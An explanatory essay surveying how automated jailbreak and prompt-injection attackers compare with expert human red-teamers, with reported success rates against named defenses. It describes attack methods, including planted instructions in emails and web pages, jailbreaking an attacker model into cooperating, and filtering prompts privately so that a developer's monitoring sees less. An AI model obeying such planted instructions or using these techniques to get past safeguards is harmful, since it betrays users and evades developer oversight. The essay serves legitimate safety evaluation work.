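# Will automated attackers match expert humans against well-defended AI models?

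## What would it mean for an automated attacker to match an expert human?

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or weapons, and add further safeguards. They test these safeguards by attacking their own systems, which they call red-teaming. Expert red-teamers, who are skilled at finding inputs that defeat safeguards, do much of this work with the developer's permission. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers also use automated attackers, which are programs or AI models that write, test and revise attacks without a person writing each one.

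When an automated attacker fails to break a model's safeguards, the developer has real evidence that they work if the attacker is as capable as the best human experts, but very little if it is weaker. "As capable" can mean several things, though, and an attacker can match experts in one sense but not another.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to open a neighbour's locked shed, a user might get the same steps by asking for them as a scene in a burglary novel. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more worrying than one that unlocks a single answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists this breadth as one of four measures of a jailbreak's severity. The others are how far the jailbreak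 takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily a malicious person could find it.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party, and the user is the victim. The attacker plants an instruction in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. For example, a recipe page could contain white text on a white background instructing any AI that reads it to end its summary with a limerick about turnips. If the user asks for a summary and gets the limerick, the injection worked. In Anthropic's example, hidden text in an email instructs an AI agent (a model that can take actions, here sending mail) to forward the last month of internal messages. The attacker can send that email to a thousand inboxes at once.

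Some researchers use the term "prompt injection" more broadly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of an attacker model of that name, also counts "direct" prompt injections, where the user's own message overrides the developer's instructions. It reports results for both kinds, which are different tasks.

### The loop that people and programs share

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes human and automated attacks as the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes an input, scores the result, selects the most promising attempts, and updates its approach before trying again. An attack is adaptive when the attacker designs or revises its inputs in response to the particular defense it faces.

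The paper describes a human and an automated version of the loop. In the human version, a contest with $20,000 in prizes, competitors wrote text that an AI agent would come across during a task. They watched the agent's reasoning and actions, learned whether the attack had worked, and tried again. In the automated version, a language model read a selection of past attempts and wrote eight new candidates at a time. A second model graded each candidate from 1 to 10, and a database kept the best one in each bracket of length and diversity, so the search kept several different ideas.

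The grading step is hard to design. If attempts are graded only pass or fail, the program can't tell whether it is making progress, so it guesses at random until something works. A finer grade fixes that, but it only approximates success, and the program will optimize the grade instead. One of the team's attackers found that repeating a string many times raised its score, but this reflected a known quirk of language models and revealed nothing about the defense.

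### Kinds of automated attacker

Gradient-based attackers use the target's internal values to calculate how swapping each token (the word fragments a model reads) would change the probability of a harmful answer, then make the most promising swaps. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to tune a 20-token suffix, or about 256,000 queries in all. Methods of this type broke image classifiers more reliably than any person could. Text is harder to attack this way because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, and Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

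Search-based attackers keep a pool of candidate texts, alter them, and retain the ones that score well. They don't need access to the target's internals. The program with the eight candidates and the database is one example.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. The attacker is rewarded for attempts that succeed, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) to make similar attempts more likely. GPT-Red is a very large example, which OpenAI produced by self-play training, in which an attacker model and defender models train together. The attacker earns reward for valid attacks, and the defenders earn it for resisting them and finishing their original task. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often got stuck on one narrow style of attack. Adding a varied set of defenders pushed it to look for each one's particular weakness. *Red-TTT*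 (2026) updates the attacker during the attack, using feedback from its attempts on the current target.

The last kind is a language model simply instructed to attack. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an attacker model writes prompts, the target answers, and a judge model grades the answer and passes comments back. The attacker's weights stay fixed, so it improves only by reading the record of earlier attempts. Its instructions generally include worked examples that people chose, so it begins with human strategies such as role-play and emotional appeal. Most methods of this kind revise only the prompts, but *AutoRISE* (2026) has a coding agent rewrite the program that generates the attacks.

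In practice, these kinds of attacker overlap. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights. Anthropic uses it to test its models.

### The layers of a defense

The innermost layer is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any found on a web page.

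Developers then train the model on attacks, rewarding it for resisting them. Wallace and colleagues point out that collections of attacks are small and that models overfit to the patterns in them. Every attacker has an attack distribution, the range of attacks it tends to produce, and a model trained on one distribution may do badly on another. Nasr and colleagues report a similar problem from a decade of work on image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed, and only generating new attacks during training gave meaningful robustness, which was still limited to the type of attack used in training.

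Safety classifiers are separate models that read inputs or outputs and block what they classify as harmful. Anthropic uses two stages for cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1. First, a detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and escalates anything related to hacking. A second language model then examines the escalated conversations, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block them. Against prompt injection, one detector inspects what an agent reads and another inspects the actions it is about to take, so an attack has to get past both. Classifiers also block some innocent requests, which limits how strict a developer can make them.

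A developer that monitors accounts across many messages can investigate and shut down one that sends four hundred variations on a forbidden request. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Tests that allow hundreds of attempts without such monitoring overstate how well attackers that depend on volume would do.

For comparing people with programs, a strong defense is one that has survived sustained attack by people or programs that adapted to it. Many published defenses have not met that standard. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, on a version of Meta's Llama model. A standard fixed attack succeeded in 1% of scenarios, while their adaptive search succeeded in 99%. Beating a defense like that is weak evidence that a program can replace an expert.

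### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access sees the target's weights and internal values, while one with black-box access sees only its responses. Nasr and colleagues further distinguish black-box access that includes the probability of each possible next token from access that includes only the finished text. Someone attacking a commercial product normally gets little more than the text, so a program that needs the weights is solving a different problem from the one a human expert faces.

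Smaller differences in access are easier to miss. GPT-Red has black-box access, but during training it often received token probabilities and a full record of what the defender did. Attackers also differ in how much information they have about the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the reinforcement-learning attackers received the methods section of each defense's paper, while the human contestants did not know which defense they faced, or whether they faced one at all. Such information can raise an attacker's success rate substantially. The search program beat MELON, a defense that runs an agent twice and compares its actions, in 76% of cases without any information about its design and in 95% with full information.

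### Why the number of attempts matters

"Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of test scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeds. The two can differ greatly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 39% in 100, and 92% in 500.

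By comparison, an expert who has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and stops after 20 attempts gets in with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Scored by scenario, the program looks slightly better than the expert, even though the expert is twenty times as effective per attempt.

However, real attempts are not independent. Anthropic reports both measures for Shade's attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model at one, ten and a hundred attempts. The formula's estimate is too high in every case, and the gap is widest at a hundred attempts.

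| Target | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Observed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, with injection detectors | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 27.5% (11 of 40 scenarios) | Anthropic |

One likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If an attack works 1% of the time in half of them and never in the rest, its average is still 0.5%, but 500 tries will break only about half the scenarios, and more tries with the same approach won't break the others. Failures also cluster because an attacker tends to repeat itself. Feedback has the opposite effect. Wallace and colleagues found that a model broke more targets when it could learn from the result of each query than when it used the same number of queries as separate tries.

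Human budgets are large too, but people count them in hours and dollars. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a prompt injection defense, seven experts worked 144 hours in total at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, or roughly 20 an hour at $7 each, and 386 of these worked on at least one model. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people held 271,588 chats and produced 8,648 successful attacks, around 3% of chats. Giving a program and a person the same number of attempts removes the program's main advantage, which is that its attempts are cheap. With equal money, though, the program may win just by making far more attempts. A fair comparison requires stating which budget was held equal, and preferably reporting results for more than one.

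### Three tests of a match

An automated attacker could match expert humans in any of three senses:

1. Equal success: it does as well as experts on the same targets, with a comparable budget.
2. Full coverage: it breaks every defense that some expert can break.
3. No human method: it does this without a person supplying the attack or the technique.

Equal success is the easiest kind of match to measure, but the result depends on which humans are compared. Open contests attract beginners as well as specialists, so the average contestant understates what an expert can do. Pooling all the contestants overstates it, because the pool succeeds whenever any one of several hundred people does. In the 2025 contest between people and a search algorithm, the size of the human lead depended heavily on which comparison was used.

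Full coverage is much more demanding. If a program breaks 90 of 100 defended systems and an expert breaks 60, the program easily meets the standard of equal success. But if three of the expert's 60 are among the ten that the program could not break, a developer who relied on the program alone would have passed three vulnerable systems as safe. *AutoPI* (2026) makes the general point that robustness is a worst-case property, so an evaluation that omits a type of attack can overstate robustness, however well the attacker adapts within the types it does use. *Render Before Reading* deals with this by pooling the attacks that people and programs found and replaying all of them. No finite trial can prove full coverage, and a single break that only an expert finds is enough to refute it, so the strength of a coverage claim depends on how much effort people put into looking for such a break.

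An automated attacker must work without a human-supplied method to replace experts rather than just multiply their work. A program that runs a person's trick ten thousand times is useful, but when defenders block the trick, a person has to think of another. Wallace and colleagues concede in a footnote that GPT-Red's higher score does not make it universally better than human red-teamers, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed.

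Deciding whether a person has supplied the attack takes some judgment. Writing a list of techniques into the automated attacker's instructions plainly counts, but choosing the target and the goal does not, because someone has to do that for a human red-teamer too. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of published material about jailbreaks, but the experts have read a great deal of it too, so it would be odd to count that against only the models.

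## How far ahead were expert humans in 2025?

In a paper published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues compared people with a search program on the same 29 test scenarios. The contestants together broke all 29, the best individual broke 75%, and the program broke 69%. People as a group were far ahead of the program, but the best individual was only slightly ahead.

Machine-learning researchers had some reason to expect programs to win easily, because programs had already done so against image classifiers.

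### Why programs beat people on images

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Its attacker tries to make it assign the wrong label by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would see no difference. Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label y for image x. The attacker then looks for the change δ that solves a well-defined problem:

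maximize L(x + δ, y), with no pixel changing by more than 8/255 of its range.

A program can calculate how L responds to a small change in each pixel, adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that raises L, and repeat. No person can do this by eye. People still designed the attacks, but they did so by writing code that computed the pixel changes.

In computer security, by contrast, attackers use many automated tools, but Nasr and colleagues argue that new attacks come mainly from human ingenuity. The exceptions are problems that reduce to simple search, such as guessing passwords or feeding a program random inputs until it crashes. They think attacking language models has more in common with computer security than with fooling image classifiers.

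Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why the image method works badly on text. Nobody has a formula for whether an answer is harmful, so there is no agreed L. Attackers instead maximize something they can calculate, such as the probability that the reply will open with a phrase of agreement. Text also has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, since an attacker can write anything at any length. Rando and colleagues argue that without tiny changes to guide it, the program's search is close to random. Many of the attacks that do work rely on an assumed persona or on persuasion over a long conversation. People already know how to use these techniques, but the techniques are hard to express as a quantity to maximize.

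The missing formula explains people's lead over automated attackers better for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. A program can easily check whether an agent sent a forbidden email, and Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear. For prompt injections, they attribute the lead to the size of the search and to attackers often not seeing an agent's intermediate steps. If they are right, automated attackers should catch up with people sooner on prompt injections than on jailbreaks.

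Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr are authors of both papers, so the papers' agreement counts for less than agreement between independent teams would. *Position* relies mainly on a 2024 experiment for evidence that people were ahead.

### A large lead over weak programs in 2024

That experiment came from the data company Scale AI. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red-teamers 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model. Up to three people worked on each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each, through an ordinary chat interface. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged it successful.

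Circuit Breakers, one of the four defenses, disrupts the model's internal activity when harmful content starts to form, which often turns the reply into gibberish. Cygnet is a commercial model that uses a similar mechanism. LAT trains the model to behave safely even when its internal activity is disturbed, and DERTA trains it to stop partway through an answer and refuse. The table gives the share of the 240 requests for which an attack worked.

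| Defense | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% (developer's own tests) | 0% (developer's own tests) |

These gaps are huge, but the people and the programs worked under different conditions. The people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successful jailbreaks took more than one turn. All six programs had to succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet available. The programs also ran on their default settings, and nobody adapted them to the defense, while the people changed their methods as they went. One tester found that a favorite trick against Cygnet almost never worked on LAT and came up with a different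 one. Two of the programs did have the advantage of reading the model's weights, which the people could not do. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison, and note that the human testing cost orders of magnitude more.

Later results on Circuit Breakers suggest that the weakness of the programs mattered a lot. In 2024, six programs together broke it on 8% of requests. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues built a reinforcement-learning attacker that broke it on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. This better program broke the defense reliably without a human attacker, but it received more feedback than the human testers had, including the probability the model assigned to the harmful text, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

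The 2024 study also found that automated tests can rank defenses in the wrong order. Cygnet withstood automated attacks better than Circuit Breakers did, but people broke Cygnet more often. This comparison is tentative because Cygnet's automated results came from a separate test that may have given the model different instructions.

People were also ahead against unlearning, a different kind of safeguard that is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues asked an unlearned model 43 biosecurity questions. The red-teamers recovered answers to 22, and the six programs together recovered 11. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and spent 240 hours.

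### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* gave its programs much of what the 2024 programs had lacked, namely large budgets and attacks that adapted to each defense. It tested twelve defenses of four types. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

- **Prompting defenses** change the text around the model's task. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds protective wording that a program has tuned against known attacks.
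- **Training defenses** teach the model to resist examples of attacks. The three in the study were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- **Filters** are safety classifiers. The team tested Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret-knowledge defenses** rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and if the model fails to repeat it, the text has probably hijacked the model. MELON compares the agent's actions across two runs.

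The team chose whichever attacks it thought most likely to work on each defense, so no defense faced all of them. It used the gradient attack only on RPO, where that attack succeeded in 96% of test cases and reinforcement learning succeeded in 98%.

The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. In each session it made five attempts at a test case, and after each attempt it saw the target's reply and a score. It trained on 32 such sessions per case. It beat StruQ in every case the team tried, and it bypassed Data Sentinel every time. Its scores against Data Sentinel stayed low until it came across a few attempts that partly worked. It quickly refined these into text that redefined the assigned task as the attacker's task.

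The search program attacked the other defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work such as managing messages and calendars. The program could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack worked. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark.

| Added defense | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on GPT-5 Mini |
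|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |

Most of the defenses did little to hinder the search program on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard worked best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% with no defense to 39%.

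The choice of model mattered more than most of the defenses. The search broke GPT-5 Mini, which had no added defense, in 75% of scenarios, less often than it broke Gemini behind any defense except PIGuard. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would produce high success rates on GPT-5 Mini too, for example by running several searches in parallel, but they did not test this. Letting one search run longer probably wouldn't help much, since progress usually stalled after 100 to 200 queries.

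So programs could already break many published defenses without human contestants. But many of those defenses had previously been tested only against fixed attacks or generic programs, which are far easier to stop than the expert attacks that Anthropic's classifiers had largely withstood.

### Why training on known attacks failed

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist prompt injections, so comparing the two models gives a fair idea of what the training achieved. The fixed attack worked on the original in 35% of scenarios and on MetaSecAlign in 5%, so a developer who ran only that attack would have seen a sevenfold improvement. The search program worked on the original in 100% of scenarios and on MetaSecAlign in 96%. Where it succeeded, it needed a median of 14 queries for the original and 37 for MetaSecAlign. The training therefore slowed the search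 but barely reduced its success rate.

In most uses of machine learning, new inputs look roughly like the training data, and a model that generalizes imperfectly is still useful. An attacker looks for the inputs where generalization fails. The reinforcement-learning attacker usually found them by writing text that imitated the developer's instructions, and the trained models still obeyed that text.

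The partial remedy for image classifiers, fresh attacks throughout training, amounts to choosing the model's weights θ to solve

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner step finds the most damaging change δ for the current model. The outer step then adjusts the weights to withstand it, and the process repeats. Training on a fixed set of attacks replaces the inner step with a predetermined list, which may no longer include the worst attack once the weights have changed.

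For images, a program can do the inner step by finding a strong attack in a moment. For text, the inner step requires a strong automated attacker, and in 2025 researchers had no reliable one. Human experts could show defenders that a model was weak, but they were much too slow to supply the fresh attacks needed at every step of training to fix it. The human lead was therefore bad news for defenders.

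### People and a program on the same scenarios

More than 500 people competed in 40 challenges for the human side of the study. Each challenge paired a user's task with a harmful one, and the organizers ran each pair with and without a defense. First prize was $8,000, and whoever found the shortest working attack on a challenge won $200.

Contestants broke every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. But most submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. These rates are hard to interpret because the prize for brevity gave people who had already succeeded a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

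The contest and the search program shared 29 scenarios, which covered several models and all the defenses the team had tested on AgentDojo. The headline comparison pools everyone who tried a scenario, usually fewer than 500 people. If 200 people make 50 attempts each, the group makes 10,000 attempts, while the program could make at most 800. The program also ran only once per scenario. Its results vary a good deal from run to run, so Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs would have raised its score.

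Comparing the program with individuals removes the humans' advantage in numbers. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke about 22 (75%), while the program broke about 20 (69%), more than either of the other two. With 29 scenarios, the standard error of a success rate near 70% is about 8.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a gap of two scenarios.

But the people had a harder job in some ways. In the contest, an attack scored only if the agent also finished the user's task, while the program could succeed even if it wrecked that task. Nasr and colleagues dropped this requirement when they counted human successes for their main results, but the contestants had still written their attacks to meet it. The contestants also did not know what defenses they faced, while the program received each filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. People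 put more effort into some scenarios than others, which probably lowered the scores of the three who tried them all.

I can't easily say how these differences balance out, and I would not read the individual results as evidence that humans were clearly more successful. The evidence of a human lead is stronger for full coverage, because the program missed nine scenarios that somebody in the contest broke, although it might have broken some of them with more runs. The program also doesn't seem to have contributed new methods. Nasr and colleagues looked over its successful attacks and noticed no completely new strategy.

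### Larger contests, and people with scripts

Gray Swan ran a much bigger contest in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and the prizes totaled $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, close to the rate in the later prompt-injection contest with 464 people. Every model failed on every type of forbidden behavior. The prize money was less than $3 per successful attack, so human attacks can be cheap when enough people compete to find them.

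Contestants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they planted instructions in material the agent would read, compared with 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly.

No automated attacker took part in this contest, so we can't use it to measure how far ahead people were. It does show how much a program can do with attacks that people have already written. The organizers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per behavior broke 20% to 60% of the behaviors, depending on the model, and ten per behavior broke close to 100% on most models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on models they weren't developed for. A developer can run a collection like this without hiring an expert, but someone has to add to it once defenders have blocked the attacks in it.

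One large dataset from the same period seems to contradict the human lead. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where the security company Dreadnode hosts hacking challenges. Across 30 challenges involving language models, users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while users who worked by hand solved 47.6%.

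In this study, though, "automated" refers to automation that users ran themselves. In 187 of the 347 cases that involved any automation, the user also attacked the same challenge by hand. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about whether a program could replace either group.

Even as a test of scripts, it is weak evidence. People who write a script for a challenge are probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8, so many of the manual failures may come from people who tried a few things and left. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes. This second selection effect helps explain why manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6.

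Persistence did help in some cases. One automated session got a database chatbot to reveal the contents of a hidden table on its 614th attempt. Mulla and colleagues think a person working by hand would probably have abandoned the approach after a few dozen tries.

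## What have reasoning, planning and learned strategies added to attacker models?

The programs that lost to people in 2024 had to succeed with a single message, while the people could hold a conversation and change their approach when the model refused. Researchers have since built attackers that plan conversations, keep a record of what worked, and train on their own successes. The best of these attackers succeed on nearly every request against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but attackers of this general type usually fail against the most robust models. It is also surprisingly hard to show that their effectiveness comes from planning.

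### How a reasoning model runs an attack

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In an attack, the target sees only the message that follows these steps, so the attacker can use them as private notes. To get instructions for opening a neighbour's locked shed, for example, the attacker might plan to start with general questions about locks and become more specific later. It then sends a message, reads the reply and updates its notes. If the target refuses because the shed belongs to somebody else, the attacker can return to an earlier topic or give a different reason for asking. A reasoning model can use the explanation in a refusal, whereas a program that receives only a score can tell only that the attempt failed.

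*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested this approach with a simple setup. Four reasoning models attacked nine target models, using 70 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and weapons. Each attacker received its goal and instructions once, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without human help. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

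The study's headline success rate is 97.14%. This means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a 5 in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, so it tells us little about any particular target. The results for individual targets vary enormously:

| Target | Requests on which at least one attacker got a 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% (2 of 70) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
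| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |

The attackers varied just as much. DeepSeek-R1 drew a response scored 5 from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%, and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, despite instructions to hide it. Sometimes it confused its role with the target's and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

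In one control experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests directly to the targets, and no target got a harm score of 5 on more than about 4% of them. In another, they gave the attacker's instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, and only 4 of 900 replies scored a 5. They conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack, but I think this goes further than the evidence. They tested only one non-reasoning attacker, on a subset of the requests, and its average harm score (0.885) was higher than that of Qwen3 235B (0.55), which does reason. The attacker's ability to stay in role may matter as much as reasoning.

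The attackers also depended on human advice for most of their technique, though they ran the conversations themselves. They failed when their instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The instructions that worked suggested persuasive strategies, and the attackers mostly used those, with little creativity. About 85% of their messages used flattery or built rapport, and 69% presented the request as education or research.

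Hagendorff and colleagues greatly reduced the attack's success by adding a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had escalated toward harm. DeepSeek-R1 then scored a 5 on 5 of 900 messages. However, the team did not revise the attacker's instructions to get around the reminder or measure how many innocent requests it would block.

### Getting the attacker to cooperate

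Capable models often refuse to help attack other models, which makes it hard to use the best available model as an attacker. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* by jailbreaking the attacker first. Scale AI released the work in February 2025 and later revised it to include newer models.

An experienced red-teamer on the team wrote a conversation that persuaded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that testing safeguards would do more good than harm, then added general guidance on jailbreaking. Placed at the start of an attack, the same text also worked on most of the other models the team tried, including models from OpenAI and Google. It failed on an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept going back to refusing, and on DeepSeek-R1, which treated the instructions as a harmful request addressed to itself. DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest attackers in the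 study by Hagendorff and colleagues, so its failure here was probably caused by the wording of the instructions rather than a lack of ability.

Once the attacker cooperates, it works in cycles with three stages:

1. Planning: it receives a harmful goal and a strategy, and writes a plan.
2. Attack: it holds a conversation with the target, usually of three to six turns.
3. Debrief: a separate judge model says whether the attack worked and why, and the attacker writes down what to improve.

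The attacker first gets up to ten cycles with a strategy it chooses, and it keeps a record of the cycles that fail. If they all fail, it works through eight strategies that experienced red-teamers wrote, with up to ten cycles each, for a maximum of 90 conversations per request.

The best attacker against GPT-4o was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on 97.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, level with expert red-teamers. The best attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was OpenAI's o3, which succeeded on 60.5%. These totals include requests on which the attacker succeeded only with a human-written strategy, and such strategies added more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against GPT-4o. Kritz and colleagues consider comparisons among their attackers more important than the comparison with people.

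The study's best evidence that feedback matters is the attackers' progress from cycle to cycle. No attacker found a useful attack in its first cycle, before it had interacted with the target. Success rates rose over later cycles, and faster for reasoning models. A test that simply asked one of these models for a jailbreak would badly underestimate what it can do.

### Is planning better than making many attempts?

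*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) got even higher success rates without planning. For each HarmBench request, it had an open model, Gemma 3 27B, write 1,000 candidate prompts in a single step, with no human-written strategies. It tried every candidate on two small Llama models, sampling five replies from each, and ranked the candidates by how many of the ten replies were harmful. Only the top 30 went to the target model, and a request counted as broken if any of them worked.

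Hu and colleagues list results for this method beside published results for others:

| Method | Approach | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model rewrites its prompt after each refusal | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| Best-of-N | A program sends random variations of the request | 88.7% | 78.0% |
| Jailbreaking to Jailbreak | A model plans conversations and reviews its failures | 97.5% | 60.5% |
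| Jailbreak-Zero | A model writes 1,000 candidates and a filter picks 30 | 99.5% | 96.0% |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two methods that rely on many attempts beat the planner. Such methods can reach a figure like 96% with a fairly low success rate per attempt. If each of 30 independent prompts has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 96%.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the two studies used different judges, and a more lenient judge could account for some of the difference. Kritz and colleagues used o3 to check their attackers' apparent successes, with a different prompt from the one that guided the attack. Hu and colleagues used only GPT-4o to judge the results on commercial models.

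Filtering the candidates first also makes the attack harder to detect. The target receives only 30 messages per request, while the thousands of failures happen on models that the attacker runs privately. A developer that monitors accounts for repeated attempts would have much less to notice than if all 1,000 candidates reached its own model. But if prompts that beat a small Llama model stopped transferring to commercial models, the filter would no longer pick the right ones.

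### Attackers that store strategies

The attackers described so far start almost from scratch with each new request, while an expert red-teamer remembers what worked earlier. AutoDAN-Turbo, from 2024, gives an attacker model a similar memory, a library of strategies. A summarizing model turns successful changes to prompts into short descriptions of strategies. When the attacker meets a new refusal, the system retrieves strategies that worked in similar situations and adds them to the attacker's instructions.

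The original AutoDAN-Turbo allowed up to 150 rounds per request. For comparison, *AutoRISE* ran a version that started from an existing library and used only two rounds, to keep its resource use close to that of the other methods. Two results labelled "AutoDAN-Turbo" may therefore reflect very different amounts of effort.

AutoRedTeamer (2025) uses two agents with a lasting memory of strategies. Newer systems are more selective about what they store. *TRACE* (2026) removes task-specific details from a successful attack and stores only the general pattern, along with a record of when it has worked. It also stores which part of a failed strategy went wrong and how to adjust it. Each such lesson must recur a set number of times before it changes the strategy library, which should stop one unlucky attempt from spoiling a good strategy.

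*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) runs several attacks in parallel and keeps two sets of strategies, one for getting past a refusal and the other for improving an answer that the target has already begun to give. A judge's feedback helps decide which set to use next. This addresses a common problem with a single numerical score, which can't distinguish a flat refusal from a cooperative but useless answer. If one attack stalls, it restarts from the best position found so far.

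It's hard to tell how much the libraries contribute. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, notes that attacks with more organized strategies often use longer conversations too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A library also doesn't guarantee a strong attacker. Hu and colleagues report that AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 26% of requests against the Llama 3 model with Circuit Breakers, the defense that disrupts harmful internal activity, while Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 83%. But Jailbreak-Zero had a large advantage because this model was one of the two it used to filter its candidates.

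### An agent that chooses among human-made attacks

People can also fill the library themselves and let an agent choose the attacks. The security company Dreadnode built such a system with more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a prompt. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) tested it on Meta's Llama Scout in May 2026. An operator described the objectives in ordinary language, and the agent then ran 674 attacks covering 68 harmful goals. The whole assessment took about three hours.

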